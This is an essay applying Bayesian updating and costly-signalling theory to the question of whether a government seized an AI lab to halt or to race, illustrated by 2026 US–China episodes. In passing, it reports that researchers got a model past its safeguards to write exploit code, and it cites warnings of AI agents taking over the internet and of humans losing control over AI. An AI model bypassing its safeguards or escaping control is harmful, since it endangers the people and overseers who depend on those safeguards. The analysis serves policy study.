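# How a rival state could tell whether a government seized an AI lab to halt development or to speed it up

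## What a government takeover of an AI lab is and why its purpose is hard to see

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Most are private companies, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Their models have uses in cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, so governments have begun to ask how much of this work they can leave to private companies. A government that decides it has left them too much may take over a lab. In such a *seizure*, the government takes the right to make decisions about the lab's training, models and releases, with or without taking ownership. No government has yet fully seized a lab.

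A government might seize an AI lab mainly to stop or slow development that it thinks dangerous (a *halting government*) or mainly to gain or keep a lead in capability (a *racing government*). The lab's own customers may not learn the motive for months. Waiting that long is riskier for a *rival*, meaning a foreign state that has to judge the motive from outside, because it should respond to a halt with restraint but may need to do the opposite in a race.

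### What there is to seize

A lab's most portable asset is its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model, and a state can copy them or lock them away like any very large file. The hardest asset to move is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A *training run* produces a model or makes it more capable, while *inference* is running a trained model, for instance to answer customers' questions. Many of the same chips can do either job, so a lab can keep its data centres busy without improving its models.

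*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, examines which of a lab's assets would survive coercion. Chips and power survive it best, because another team can use new processors immediately and a state can turn an existing data centre over to a new user in weeks, though new chip orders take months or years. Datasets, training routines and details of model design can move faster than hardware, but they often fit badly into another lab's work. Tacit knowledge, such as the judgement that lets a few researchers work out why an expensive training run went wrong, hardly transfers, and the people who have it can resign or stop working late.

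The last asset is control over a model's release, meaning who may use it and when, which a government can take by sending a letter.

jhallard also imagined a government that coerces a lab step by step. The lab delivers a compelled retraining of its model, but in twice the usual time. A few senior researchers leave, investors take fright, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is one insider's thought experiment and says nothing about how often such a thing would happen. It does spoil an easy inference, though. A lab that slows down after a seizure may belong to a halting government, or to a racing government that is bad at running labs. The effect may also fade. As labs automate their own research, jhallard expects them to depend less on scientists who can walk out and more on a few executives, whom governments know how to handle.

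### Where control begins

A government can take over a lab in stages. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in June 2026, describes the likely American path. The first stage is visibility, in which labs report their safety tests, large computing clusters and accidents to the government. The Biden administration required some of this reporting in 2023. The second is conditional permission, in which the government controls access to frontier training runs, holds back certain deployments and restricts the release of weights. The third is operational integration, in which labs do classified development work, selected models are kept in secure facilities, and officials direct chips and electricity to the projects they favour. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

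By that measure, the United States was still mostly at the first stage in mid-2026. An executive order that June rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day channel for giving the government access to new models before release. But several AI executives reportedly believed the government now expected early access, and if companies don't feel free to decline, the voluntary scheme is already partway to requiring the government's permission.

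On the definition above, seizure begins in the middle of this range. A government that can forbid a training run has taken a decision right even if every share stays in private hands. Ownership is a poor guide to seizure, because a state could hold a large stake without ever deciding what the lab trains. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* described reported talks between the Trump administration and the major labs about equity stakes, and R Street Institute noted Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Much of the interest in such schemes is in sharing the wealth from AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also points out that a government project that monopolised the necessary computing resources could end frontier training everywhere else in the country without nationalising any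 company.

The moment of takeover is even harder to identify in China, because the government already shapes what labs do through model registration, data rules, procurement, compute allocation and party channels. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. It suggests that even in an emergency, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct administrative instructions, and would formally expropriate only a firm that had become both central and unmanageable. Beijing also has a practical reason to hold back, since China's best labs depend on engineers who have other options and a blunt takeover could drive them away.

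Some recent measures in China show how gradual the process can be. In May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly had to get official approval before travelling abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The government had already stopped the founders of Manus, a Chinese-born AI company based in Singapore, from leaving China. Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* carried an unconfirmed report that the state's AI investment fund was the only investor in the funding round to receive voting rights. None of these steps is a seizure. If decision rights over DeepSeek do one day pass to the state, a foreign analyst might find a dozen possible dates for the transfer and no announcement of it.

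### Why the first steps look alike

The calculations from here on use an invented case with invented numbers. State A seizes a lab with three campuses that together draw 2 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The lab is six months ahead of the best lab in State B, the rival.

On the first morning, State B's analysts see soldiers at the gates of all three campuses. State A has reason to guard the weights against theft whether it plans to use them or shelve them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists strict personnel, physical and computer security among the advantages of a national AI project. It also lists a disadvantage, which is that other states may fear the project's AI will be used against them, and guarding the campuses does nothing to ease that fear.

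By noon State A has recalled the lab's staff from leave and stopped them from travelling. A government that wants to speed up development needs the researchers at work, but so does one that wants to halt it, at least at first, because only they know which training runs are under way, where the copies of the weights are, and how to shut the systems down without losing track of something. A government that wants to halt development also has reason to keep them from taking the work to a lab abroad.

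In the afternoon State A suspends the release of the lab's newest model. It may be doing this because the model is dangerous, or because it wants to keep the model for its own agencies and use the chips that would have served customers for more training. The order itself may not make the reason clear. When Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, its letter gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even if State A goes on to stop every other frontier lab in the country, it could be trying either to halt development or to speed it up, since a government trying to speed it up might be gathering the nation's chips into one project.

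A government would keep the takeover secret with either motive. If it were halting development, it would want to hide how to build whatever had alarmed it, and if it were racing, it would want to hide its progress. To tell the motives apart, State B needs to see actions that a government with the other motive would lose too much by copying. Guards and recall notices don't meet that test because either government could easily use them.

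State B's analysts will also come to these events with preconceptions, and analysts tend to keep the reading they started with when the evidence fits both. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind. Those writers consistently treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. The Cairo Review found the same habit on both sides in 2026. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models as proof that Washington would override private safety commitments, and American analysts often regarded Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

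### What each mistake costs

If State B trusts a State A that is racing, it holds back while State A's lead grows, and may have no good response by the time it learns the truth. The worst outcome would be what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could deliver one, as does the political scientist James Fearon in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power safe, because the attacker could never test the plan in the real world and the defender has decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. If he is right, a State B with a secure nuclear arsenal risks influence,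 wealth and conventional military strength by misplacing its trust, but probably not its survival. The argument offers little reassurance to a State B without such an arsenal.

The opposite mistake is to treat a halt as a race. State B, afraid of being overtaken, then takes *preventive action*, which may mean sabotage, an attack, or a crash programme of its own. The crash programme is in one respect the most perverse of these, though it looks the mildest, because State B would be rushing into work that State A had just stopped as too dangerous. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that competitors under this kind of pressure cut corners on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies defeat, war and humanity's complete loss of control over AI as dangers of such a race. State A would also have a strong reason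 to give up its halt if it saw State B accelerate.

An attack could go wrong faster. Patell and Guest note that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war as the lesser evil, though the estimates they survey of how likely any of this is differ enormously. The danger exists even if State A is not close to a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders can decide to attack because of what they believe about a technology, regardless of what it can really do. Those beliefs rest on poor measurements because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

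The two mistakes also differ in how far State B can undo them. If it trusts a racer for a month before realising its mistake, it has lost a month of preparation. If it mistakes a halt for a race, it may launch an attack, which it cannot undo, or start a crash programme. It can call off the programme only if State A believes that the work has really stopped, so State B would have to prove about its own programme what it could not determine about State A's.

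### Motive and trajectory

State B may care less about why State A took the lab than about whether the lab's capability is growing and, if not, how soon it could start growing again. Knowing State A's motive would not settle the question about capability, or vice versa.

A little arithmetic shows how far they can come apart. Measure State A's lead in months, and let *a* be its pace of progress relative to State B's, which stays steady. After *t* months the lead is

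lead = 6 + (*a* − 1) × *t*

If State A stops completely, *a* is 0, and its six-month lead falls by half in three months and disappears in six. If it carries on as before, *a* is 1 and the lead stays at six months. If it pools the country's chips and doubles its pace, *a* is 2, and the lead grows to nine months after three months and to twelve months after six.

Now suppose that State A seized the lab for honest reasons and halts development for three months. Then a new leader takes office, or the old one loses patience, and the lab restarts at double pace. The lead drops to three months during the halt but returns to six by the end of the half-year, the same as if State A had never halted. Even if State B had correctly identified the motive on the first day, it would have gained nothing lasting from the halt. Returning to restricted development, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before others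 can respond is called a *breakout*. State B could fare worse than in this example, which uses a constant pace after the restart. If AI systems help to build better successors, as Rendall and colleagues think they may already be starting to do, that pace would keep rising.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why good intentions today are weak evidence of later conduct. The first, the *type shift* problem, is that intentions change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. The second, the *power shift* problem, is that a promise that binds a state of ordinary strength may not bind it after AI has made it much stronger. Patell and Guest are writing about how a country would use powerful AI, but both problems apply equally to a promise not to build it.

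Motive still matters because it affects how likely a breakout is and determines whether State A would match State B's restraint or exploit it. Trajectory, however, depends more on physical things that State B may be able to observe. If State A kept its 2 gigawatts of chips installed, the weights in a vault and the researchers on the payroll, it could restart in weeks. If it instead sent the chips away and let the staff leave, so that rebuilding took six months on top of the three-month halt, State B would be three months ahead when training resumed.

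## Listing the possible motives and setting the starting odds

State B's analysts will already have some idea of State A's motives before the seizure begins. Writing it down forces them to list the possible motives and assign each a probability. Whether State A wants to halt development or speed it up matters most for State B's response, but governments can take over a lab for other reasons too, and an analyst who leaves those out will misjudge how likely the two main motives are.

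### Six motives to keep open

The table lists six explanations. For each, it gives what State B should expect to see in the first weeks and which part of State A's government would probably be in charge. There is no record of full seizures, so these predictions are deductions from what each motive would require.

| Motive | First weeks | Likely agency in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training stops at this lab and at others in the country. The order has no end date, and officials describe the danger. | An AI safety-testing body or a civilian regulator |
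| Race | Training continues or grows. The government brings in chips and researchers from other labs, and its own agencies get the newest models. | The defence ministry or an intelligence agency |
| Secure the weights and continue | Guards, staff vetting and new computer security arrive. Training dips for some days and then recovers. | Counter-intelligence or cyber security |
| Pause now and race later | Training stops, but chip deliveries and building work go on and the staff stay on the payroll. | The same agency as for a halt, or a temporary committee |
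| Deny access to foreigners | Foreign users and foreign staff lose access. Users at home keep it or soon get it back, and training continues. | The export-control office |
| Domestic politics | Officials attack the lab's leaders by name and leave its competitors alone. The terms soften once the company gives way. | The leader's own office, prosecutors or financial regulators |

A government can have more than one of these motives at once. For example, a minister who is afraid of the model and a general who wants to use it can both sign the same order.

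The hardest motives to tell apart are halting development and pausing before a race, because training stops in both cases. They differ in what State A keeps ready, which takes months to become visible. State A's leaders may not have decided which of the two they are doing.

The choice of agency is useful evidence because it usually becomes public early, and each agency has its own legal powers and habits. An export-control office can stop foreigners from using a model but has no particular reason to care whether training continues, while a defence ministry has uses for whatever the training produces. But a department's name can mislead. The US Department of Commerce administers export controls and also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Putting Commerce in charge would therefore fit either a halt or a denial of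 access, and State B would need to know which office was making the decisions. A government in a hurry may also choose an agency simply because it already has a law it can use.

### Updating the odds

Suppose State B starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a halt. That means one chance of a halt for every four chances of something else, or 20%. Each new piece of evidence then changes the odds by multiplication:

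new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if State A is halting than if it is not. Suppose State A publishes the test results that alarmed it within a week, and State B's analysts judge that 60% of halting governments would do this but 20% of the others would. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that State A is halting rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

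Counting cases gives the same answer. In a hundred seizures like this one, 20 would be halts. Of those 20, 12 would come with published test results, and so would 16 of the other 80. State B now knows that its case is one of those 28, of which 12 are halts.

Soldiers at the gates are about equally likely in any kind of seizure, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a halt stay at 1 to 4. Evidence that is a third as likely under a halt as otherwise lowers the odds to 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%.

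The same method works with all six motives, and it shows why State B should not cut the list to two. Suppose State A's first order bars foreigners from using the lab's models and doesn't mention training. The numbers below are invented.

| Motive | Starting share | Chance of such an order under this motive | Share after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Race | 25% | 20% | 18% |
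| Secure and continue | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Pause, then race | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Deny foreigners | 15% | 90% | 48% |
| Domestic politics | 10% | 20% | 7% |

To get the last column, State B multiplies the two numbers in each row and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The order makes a halt much less likely. It also makes a race less likely, because most of the probability goes to denying foreigners. An analyst who considered only halting and racing would find the order four times as likely under a race and would be 83% sure that State A was racing, compared with 18% using the fuller list.

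There is an almost 90% chance that State A seized the lab to race, secure the weights or deny foreigners access, and training continues in all three cases. State B should therefore expect the lab's models to keep improving, but it has no good grounds yet for treating State A as an aggressor.

### The American directive of June 2026

The invented order resembles a real one. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cyber security. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had warned Fable 5 could do serious damage without its safeguards.

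Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. This account comes from *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which relied on anonymous officials. The officials said that over the next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

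Anthropic did not, and late on Friday 12 June it received an export-control directive barring every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use.

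The visible effect was therefore much broader than the government's order. A foreign analyst who looked only at the service would have seen America's most powerful public model vanish for all users, which looks like a halt. The text of the directive pointed instead to a denial of access, since it covered only two of Anthropic's models and did not stop the company from training new ones.

The order in which users regained access also favoured denial. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A government that wanted to keep foreigners out would readmit its own users first, but so might one that was being careful. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that Anthropic had originally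 released the models in the same order, to a select group and then to the public.

The government's reasons are harder to establish. American officials said on the record that the motive was security. Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on the critical infrastructure of the United States and its allies. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the review of Fable 5 had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement fits an attempt to speed up development better than an attempt to halt it, but an official who had just approved a popular American product would probably say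 the same thing whatever the original worry had been.

Anonymous sources gave more reasons but agreed on them less. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weakness. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a single source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) treated that claim as unconfirmed. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters account in the South China Morning Post, described a broader concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models.

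Anthropic disputed the technical case. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, into writing code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, keeping this ability from China would have achieved very little, and the government either misread Amazon's report or had reasons it didn't give.

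One possible motive was retaliation in a domestic dispute. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Three days after the June directive, a headline by Combs (2026) asked, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech in that earlier dispute. In September a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and upheld a parallel designation made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Since judges who had the government's own filings disagreed about its motive, a foreign analyst should consider both security and retaliation possible.

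The motive isn't clear from the agencies involved either. Commerce issued the order, which is consistent with a wish to deny access, but its testing centre, CAISI, then examined the old and new safeguards, which fits a safety concern. The Treasury secretary's prominent role doesn't fit any motive in the table well, though Helberg mentioned protecting the financial sector.

The episode ended with Anthropic promising the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and limiting access to vetted partners. In one month the government had gained considerable influence over when the country's leading labs release their models, without stopping any of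 them from training new ones.

### How Beijing responded to Mythos and to Amodei's essay

For a Chinese analyst, the most troubling moment of the June episode may have been the partial restoration, when American agencies could use Mythos 5 and nobody in China could. In early August Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that officials in Beijing feared the United States could turn Mythos and similar models into offensive cyber weapons, and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for ordinary purposes. The report was widely repeated, including by Stan (2026) in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, but every version relies on the same unnamed sources, so State B should count them as one piece of evidence. InternetUA's fuller version, *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), adds that Beijing planned no immediate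 action against American developers but was preparing possible sanctions in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. With a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seven weeks away, the sources may have wanted Washington to hear that.

Better evidence came in September, when China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed a similar worry in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. So the fear is probably real, though officials express it more mildly in public. If soldiers surrounded a data centre that held such a model, Chinese officials who already think of it as a potential weapon would see the military taking control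 of a weapon.

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He acknowledged that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

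The Chinese government's reply was fairly restrained. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one. The state-run Global Times went much further in an editorial, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and its talk of security a cover for containing China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in June by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, had already attacked an Anthropic policy paper for urging Washington to slow China's AI development.

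An editorial in a state newspaper shows which interpretation the authorities are willing to spread, but their own view may be more complicated. A ministry statement commits the government slightly more, and Guo's left room for talks.

The editorial's suspicion was reasonable up to a point. Someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown but didn't trust China would want the chip controls to stay, and so would someone who wanted only to preserve America's lead. The demand for chip controls therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives Beijing almost no evidence about Amodei's sincerity. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it from China while restricting China's access to compute. The editorial is a weaker guide to American policy, because Amodei runs a company that had spent much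 of the year in conflict with its own government, and Trump brushed aside calls to slow AI down the day after the essay appeared.

Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog about not wanting Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated the post, in which Liu also explained continuing with work that may soon make Liu's own skills obsolete by saying that other companies would build the models anyway. This is one engineer's opinion, but an engineer who assumes nobody else will stop would need a lot of evidence to believe that an American lab had.

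### Trump on racing and guardrails

Trump has publicly supported both caution and speed on AI. In late July, as InternetUA relayed, he told reporters that the government had to be careful both ways and should not restrict American companies so much that they fell behind China. In September he said "whoever wins AI, wins". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

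These statements conflict less than they seem to, because in both July and November Trump accepts some limits on condition that they don't cost the United States its lead. A president with that view is unlikely to order a halt that binds only American labs, but he might agree to one that also binds China, or to a pause short enough to preserve the American lead. If this reading is right, State B should assign most of its probability of a halt to a conditional one.

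In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Based on the table above, that choice fits a race or an effort to secure the weights better than a halt, which would more naturally be led by a body that tests models. But a government that would halt only if its rivals did too would also need spy agencies to monitor them. Suppose the appointment is twice as likely if Washington does not intend to halt. Odds of 1 to 4 that it does would then fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. A much larger change would be hard to justify because this is only one appointment, and the task force has not seized anything.

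### How Washington reads Chinese control

Now suppose China is State A and the United States is the rival. Washington starts out believing that the Chinese state already directs China's labs. Helberg contrasted China's state-led approach with America's reliance on its "incredible companies". An American analyst who thinks this way would be less surprised by a formal takeover of DeepSeek than by a takeover of an American lab, and would be inclined to see the DeepSeek takeover as another step in a national effort to catch up.

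China's record is mixed. According to the China analysts Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, Beijing requires security assessments of AI models and tests how well they anticipate the government's political sensitivities. It has restricted some researchers' travel and ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up whose founders it had kept from leaving the country. It has also blocked Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, which Wang and Gewirtz explain as an attempt to favour China's own chip industry. A fall in compute therefore doesn't prove a halt, because a government may accept slower training now in order to depend less on its rival later.

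Wang and Gewirtz also cite the case of Jack Ma, the Alibaba co-founder who publicly criticised Chinese regulators in 2020. The authorities cancelled the public offering of his financial company, Ant Group, and began a regulatory campaign that affected most of the country's technology firms. Alibaba's shares have since lost about two-thirds of their value. Beijing has shown that it will badly damage one of its own leading companies, so American analysts should give domestic politics more weight in China than the invented table did.

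A Chinese halt might come from the same source. The first risk on Chen Yixin's list was AI's threat to China's "political security", ahead of cyberattacks. If the government stopped a training run because it could not control what the model would say about the Communist Party, few American safety researchers would recognise the motive, but the training would still have stopped. If a spy chief is in charge, a halt is somewhat less likely in Washington, but that might make no difference in Beijing, where the minister of state security has called for a faster build-up of systems for managing AI risk.

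The American and Chinese governments have begun to restrict similar things. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and other firms to discuss limiting access to the country's best models and treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security crime. American officials who had just defended their own restrictions as protection for critical infrastructure could hardly treat similar Chinese restrictions as clear evidence of racing. Chinese state media had already made that mistake about the United States. In April, *The fight to control AI* (Alvarez, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, presented the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign that Washington wanted to turn private AI companies into extensions of state power, and China as the country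 that favoured restraint.

### Choosing a number

State B can get a rough starting figure by counting. The US government made three notable interventions against its own frontier labs in the first half of 2026: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the June directive and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. None was a halt. It would be rash to conclude that the chance of a halt is zero, and an old formula called Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary case of each kind to the count:

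chance of a halt = (halts + 1) / (interventions + 2) = (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%

That gives the odds of 1 to 4 used above, or a 20% chance of a halt. This estimate is rough, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of a halt, which is too high, and because the three interventions came from one administration in four months, so they are hardly independent. Adding the Chinese measures on chips, travel and Manus makes six interventions without a halt and lowers the chance to 1 in 8, or about 13%.

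The larger problem is that a seizure would be far more drastic than any of these. Something would probably have frightened the government into it, and it could halt out of fear of the technology or race out of fear of a rival. The starting odds should therefore depend on what happened just before the seizure. Suppose State A acts a week after one of its lab's models has caused a serious public accident. If such accidents come before halts three times as often as before other seizures, State B should raise its starting estimate of a halt from 20% to 43%. If State A instead acts a week after State B has announced a breakthrough of its own, State B should lower that estimate.

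For an American seizure with no obvious trigger, starting odds of a halt anywhere between 1 to 9 and 1 to 2 seem defensible. Evidence three times as likely under a halt as otherwise would move an analyst who starts at 1 to 9 from 10% to 25%, and one who starts at 1 to 2 from 33% to 60%. The two may then argue about what the evidence means when they disagree only about the starting odds. To reach even odds, the first analyst needs evidence nine times as likely under a halt, and the second needs evidence twice as likely.

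None of the government actions in 2026 halted training. They give State B some idea of what governments do when they want to keep a model from foreigners, discipline a company or inspect a product before its release, but no example of what a government does when it wants to halt development. Every estimate of how likely an observation is under a halt therefore remains a matter of judgement. They also can't show that Washington or Beijing would refuse to halt, since neither has yet faced a danger that it thought called for one.

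## Testing an action by what it would cost a racing government

State B needs what political scientists call a *costly signal*, an action too expensive for a government with the other motive to copy.

The idea comes from economics. In the 1970s Michael Spence showed that a university degree could help employers recognise able workers even if it taught nothing useful for the job, as long as less able people found it harder to earn. If everyone found the degree equally hard and wanted the job equally, having one would not be a sign of ability.

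### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applies this thinking to states and describes two kinds of signal. Leaders can *sink costs* by doing something expensive upfront, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by making a promise that would harm them only if they broke it, usually by angering the public that heard it.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that sinking costs and tying hands differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal.

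| Kind | When State A pays | Does the cost depend on what State A does later? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Keeping account of the chips in its data centres for years |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, State A can earn it back | Research on making models easier to interpret |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, State A pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test and evaluate its models |

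The examples are based on work by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, which applied the four kinds to AI in 2023. Interpretability research counts as a reducible cost because its benefits later offset what State A spent on it, if State A really intends to understand its models before building more.

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes a war less harmful to the country that has one. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence learned that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Those preparations wouldn't help the United States win a battle, but the report was among those that reached Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. The equivalent for a halt would be a preparation that makes a long stop easier to bear, such as finding other work for the lab's researchers.

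Quek also tested how convincing each kind is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal, at a cost to the country of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. Costs that were sunk, paid in installments or due only on a broken promise made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs were the only kind that helped even when they were low. The participants were ordinary people judging a threat, whereas State B's analysts have to judge a reassurance, but the result is a reason to doubt that a string of small gestures will convince anyone.

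### When a pause separates the two motives

An action distinguishes the two motives if a racing government would lose more by taking it than it would gain from convincing its rival that it is halting development, while a government that really is halting would lose less than it would gain. Either government gains safety from being believed, because the rival state then has no reason to take preventive action. A halting government gains little else, but a racing government can also use the time to build its lead.

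Suppose the action is a pause in training. Each month of the pause, a racing government loses 10 and a halting government loses 2, in whatever units State A's leaders use to weigh gains and losses. Being believed is worth 50 to the racing government and 15 to the halting one.

| Length of pause | Cost to a racing government, which gains 50 | Cost to a halting government, which gains 15 | Who would do it |
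|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | 8 | Both |
| 6 months | 60 | 12 | Only the halting government |
| 8 months | 80 | 16 | Neither |

A racing government would not think a pause longer than 5 months was worthwhile (50 ÷ 10), while a halting government would accept a pause of up to 7.5 months (15 ÷ 2). A rival could therefore tell the two apart only if the pause lasted more than 5 months and no more than 7.5.

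Now let being left alone be worth 100 to the racing government, perhaps because it believes it is close to a decisive breakthrough. It would then fake a pause of up to 10 months, but an honest government would still give up after 7.5, so no length works. In general, a workable length exists only if

racer's gain ÷ racer's monthly cost < halter's gain ÷ halter's monthly cost

A racing government loses five times as much per month of the pause as a halting one, so the method fails if being believed is worth at least five times as much to the racing government as to the halting one. It also fails if the racing government loses too little by pausing. For instance, it loses less if it keeps adding chips throughout the pause.

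In the example, State A began with a six-month lead. If State B keeps working while State A pauses for five months, that lead shrinks to one month. State A would therefore lose most of its lead by the time it had proved its sincerity. That suits State B very well, but it may also discourage an honest State A from trying to prove its sincerity this way.

State B will never know these losses and gains exactly. Suppose it thinks being believed is equally likely to be worth 50 or 100 to a racing government. Such a government would lose 60 from a six-month pause, so it would fake one only if being believed were worth 100, while a halting government would always pause. The pause is therefore twice as likely under a halt as under a race. If those are the only two possibilities and State B started at odds of 1 to 4 for a halt, seeing the pause should move it to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of a halt.

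State B can also improve the test by changing how much a government gains from being trusted. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) suggests that a worried state can take limited precautions however the other state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. Suppose State B's precautions reduce the racing government's gain from 100 to 60 and the halting government's from 15 to 13. A pause of between 6 and 6.5 months would then separate the two, whereas no pause did before. But if the precautions were harsh enough to cut the halting government's gain below 12, no pause would separate them, because the halting government would have too little reason to prove itself.

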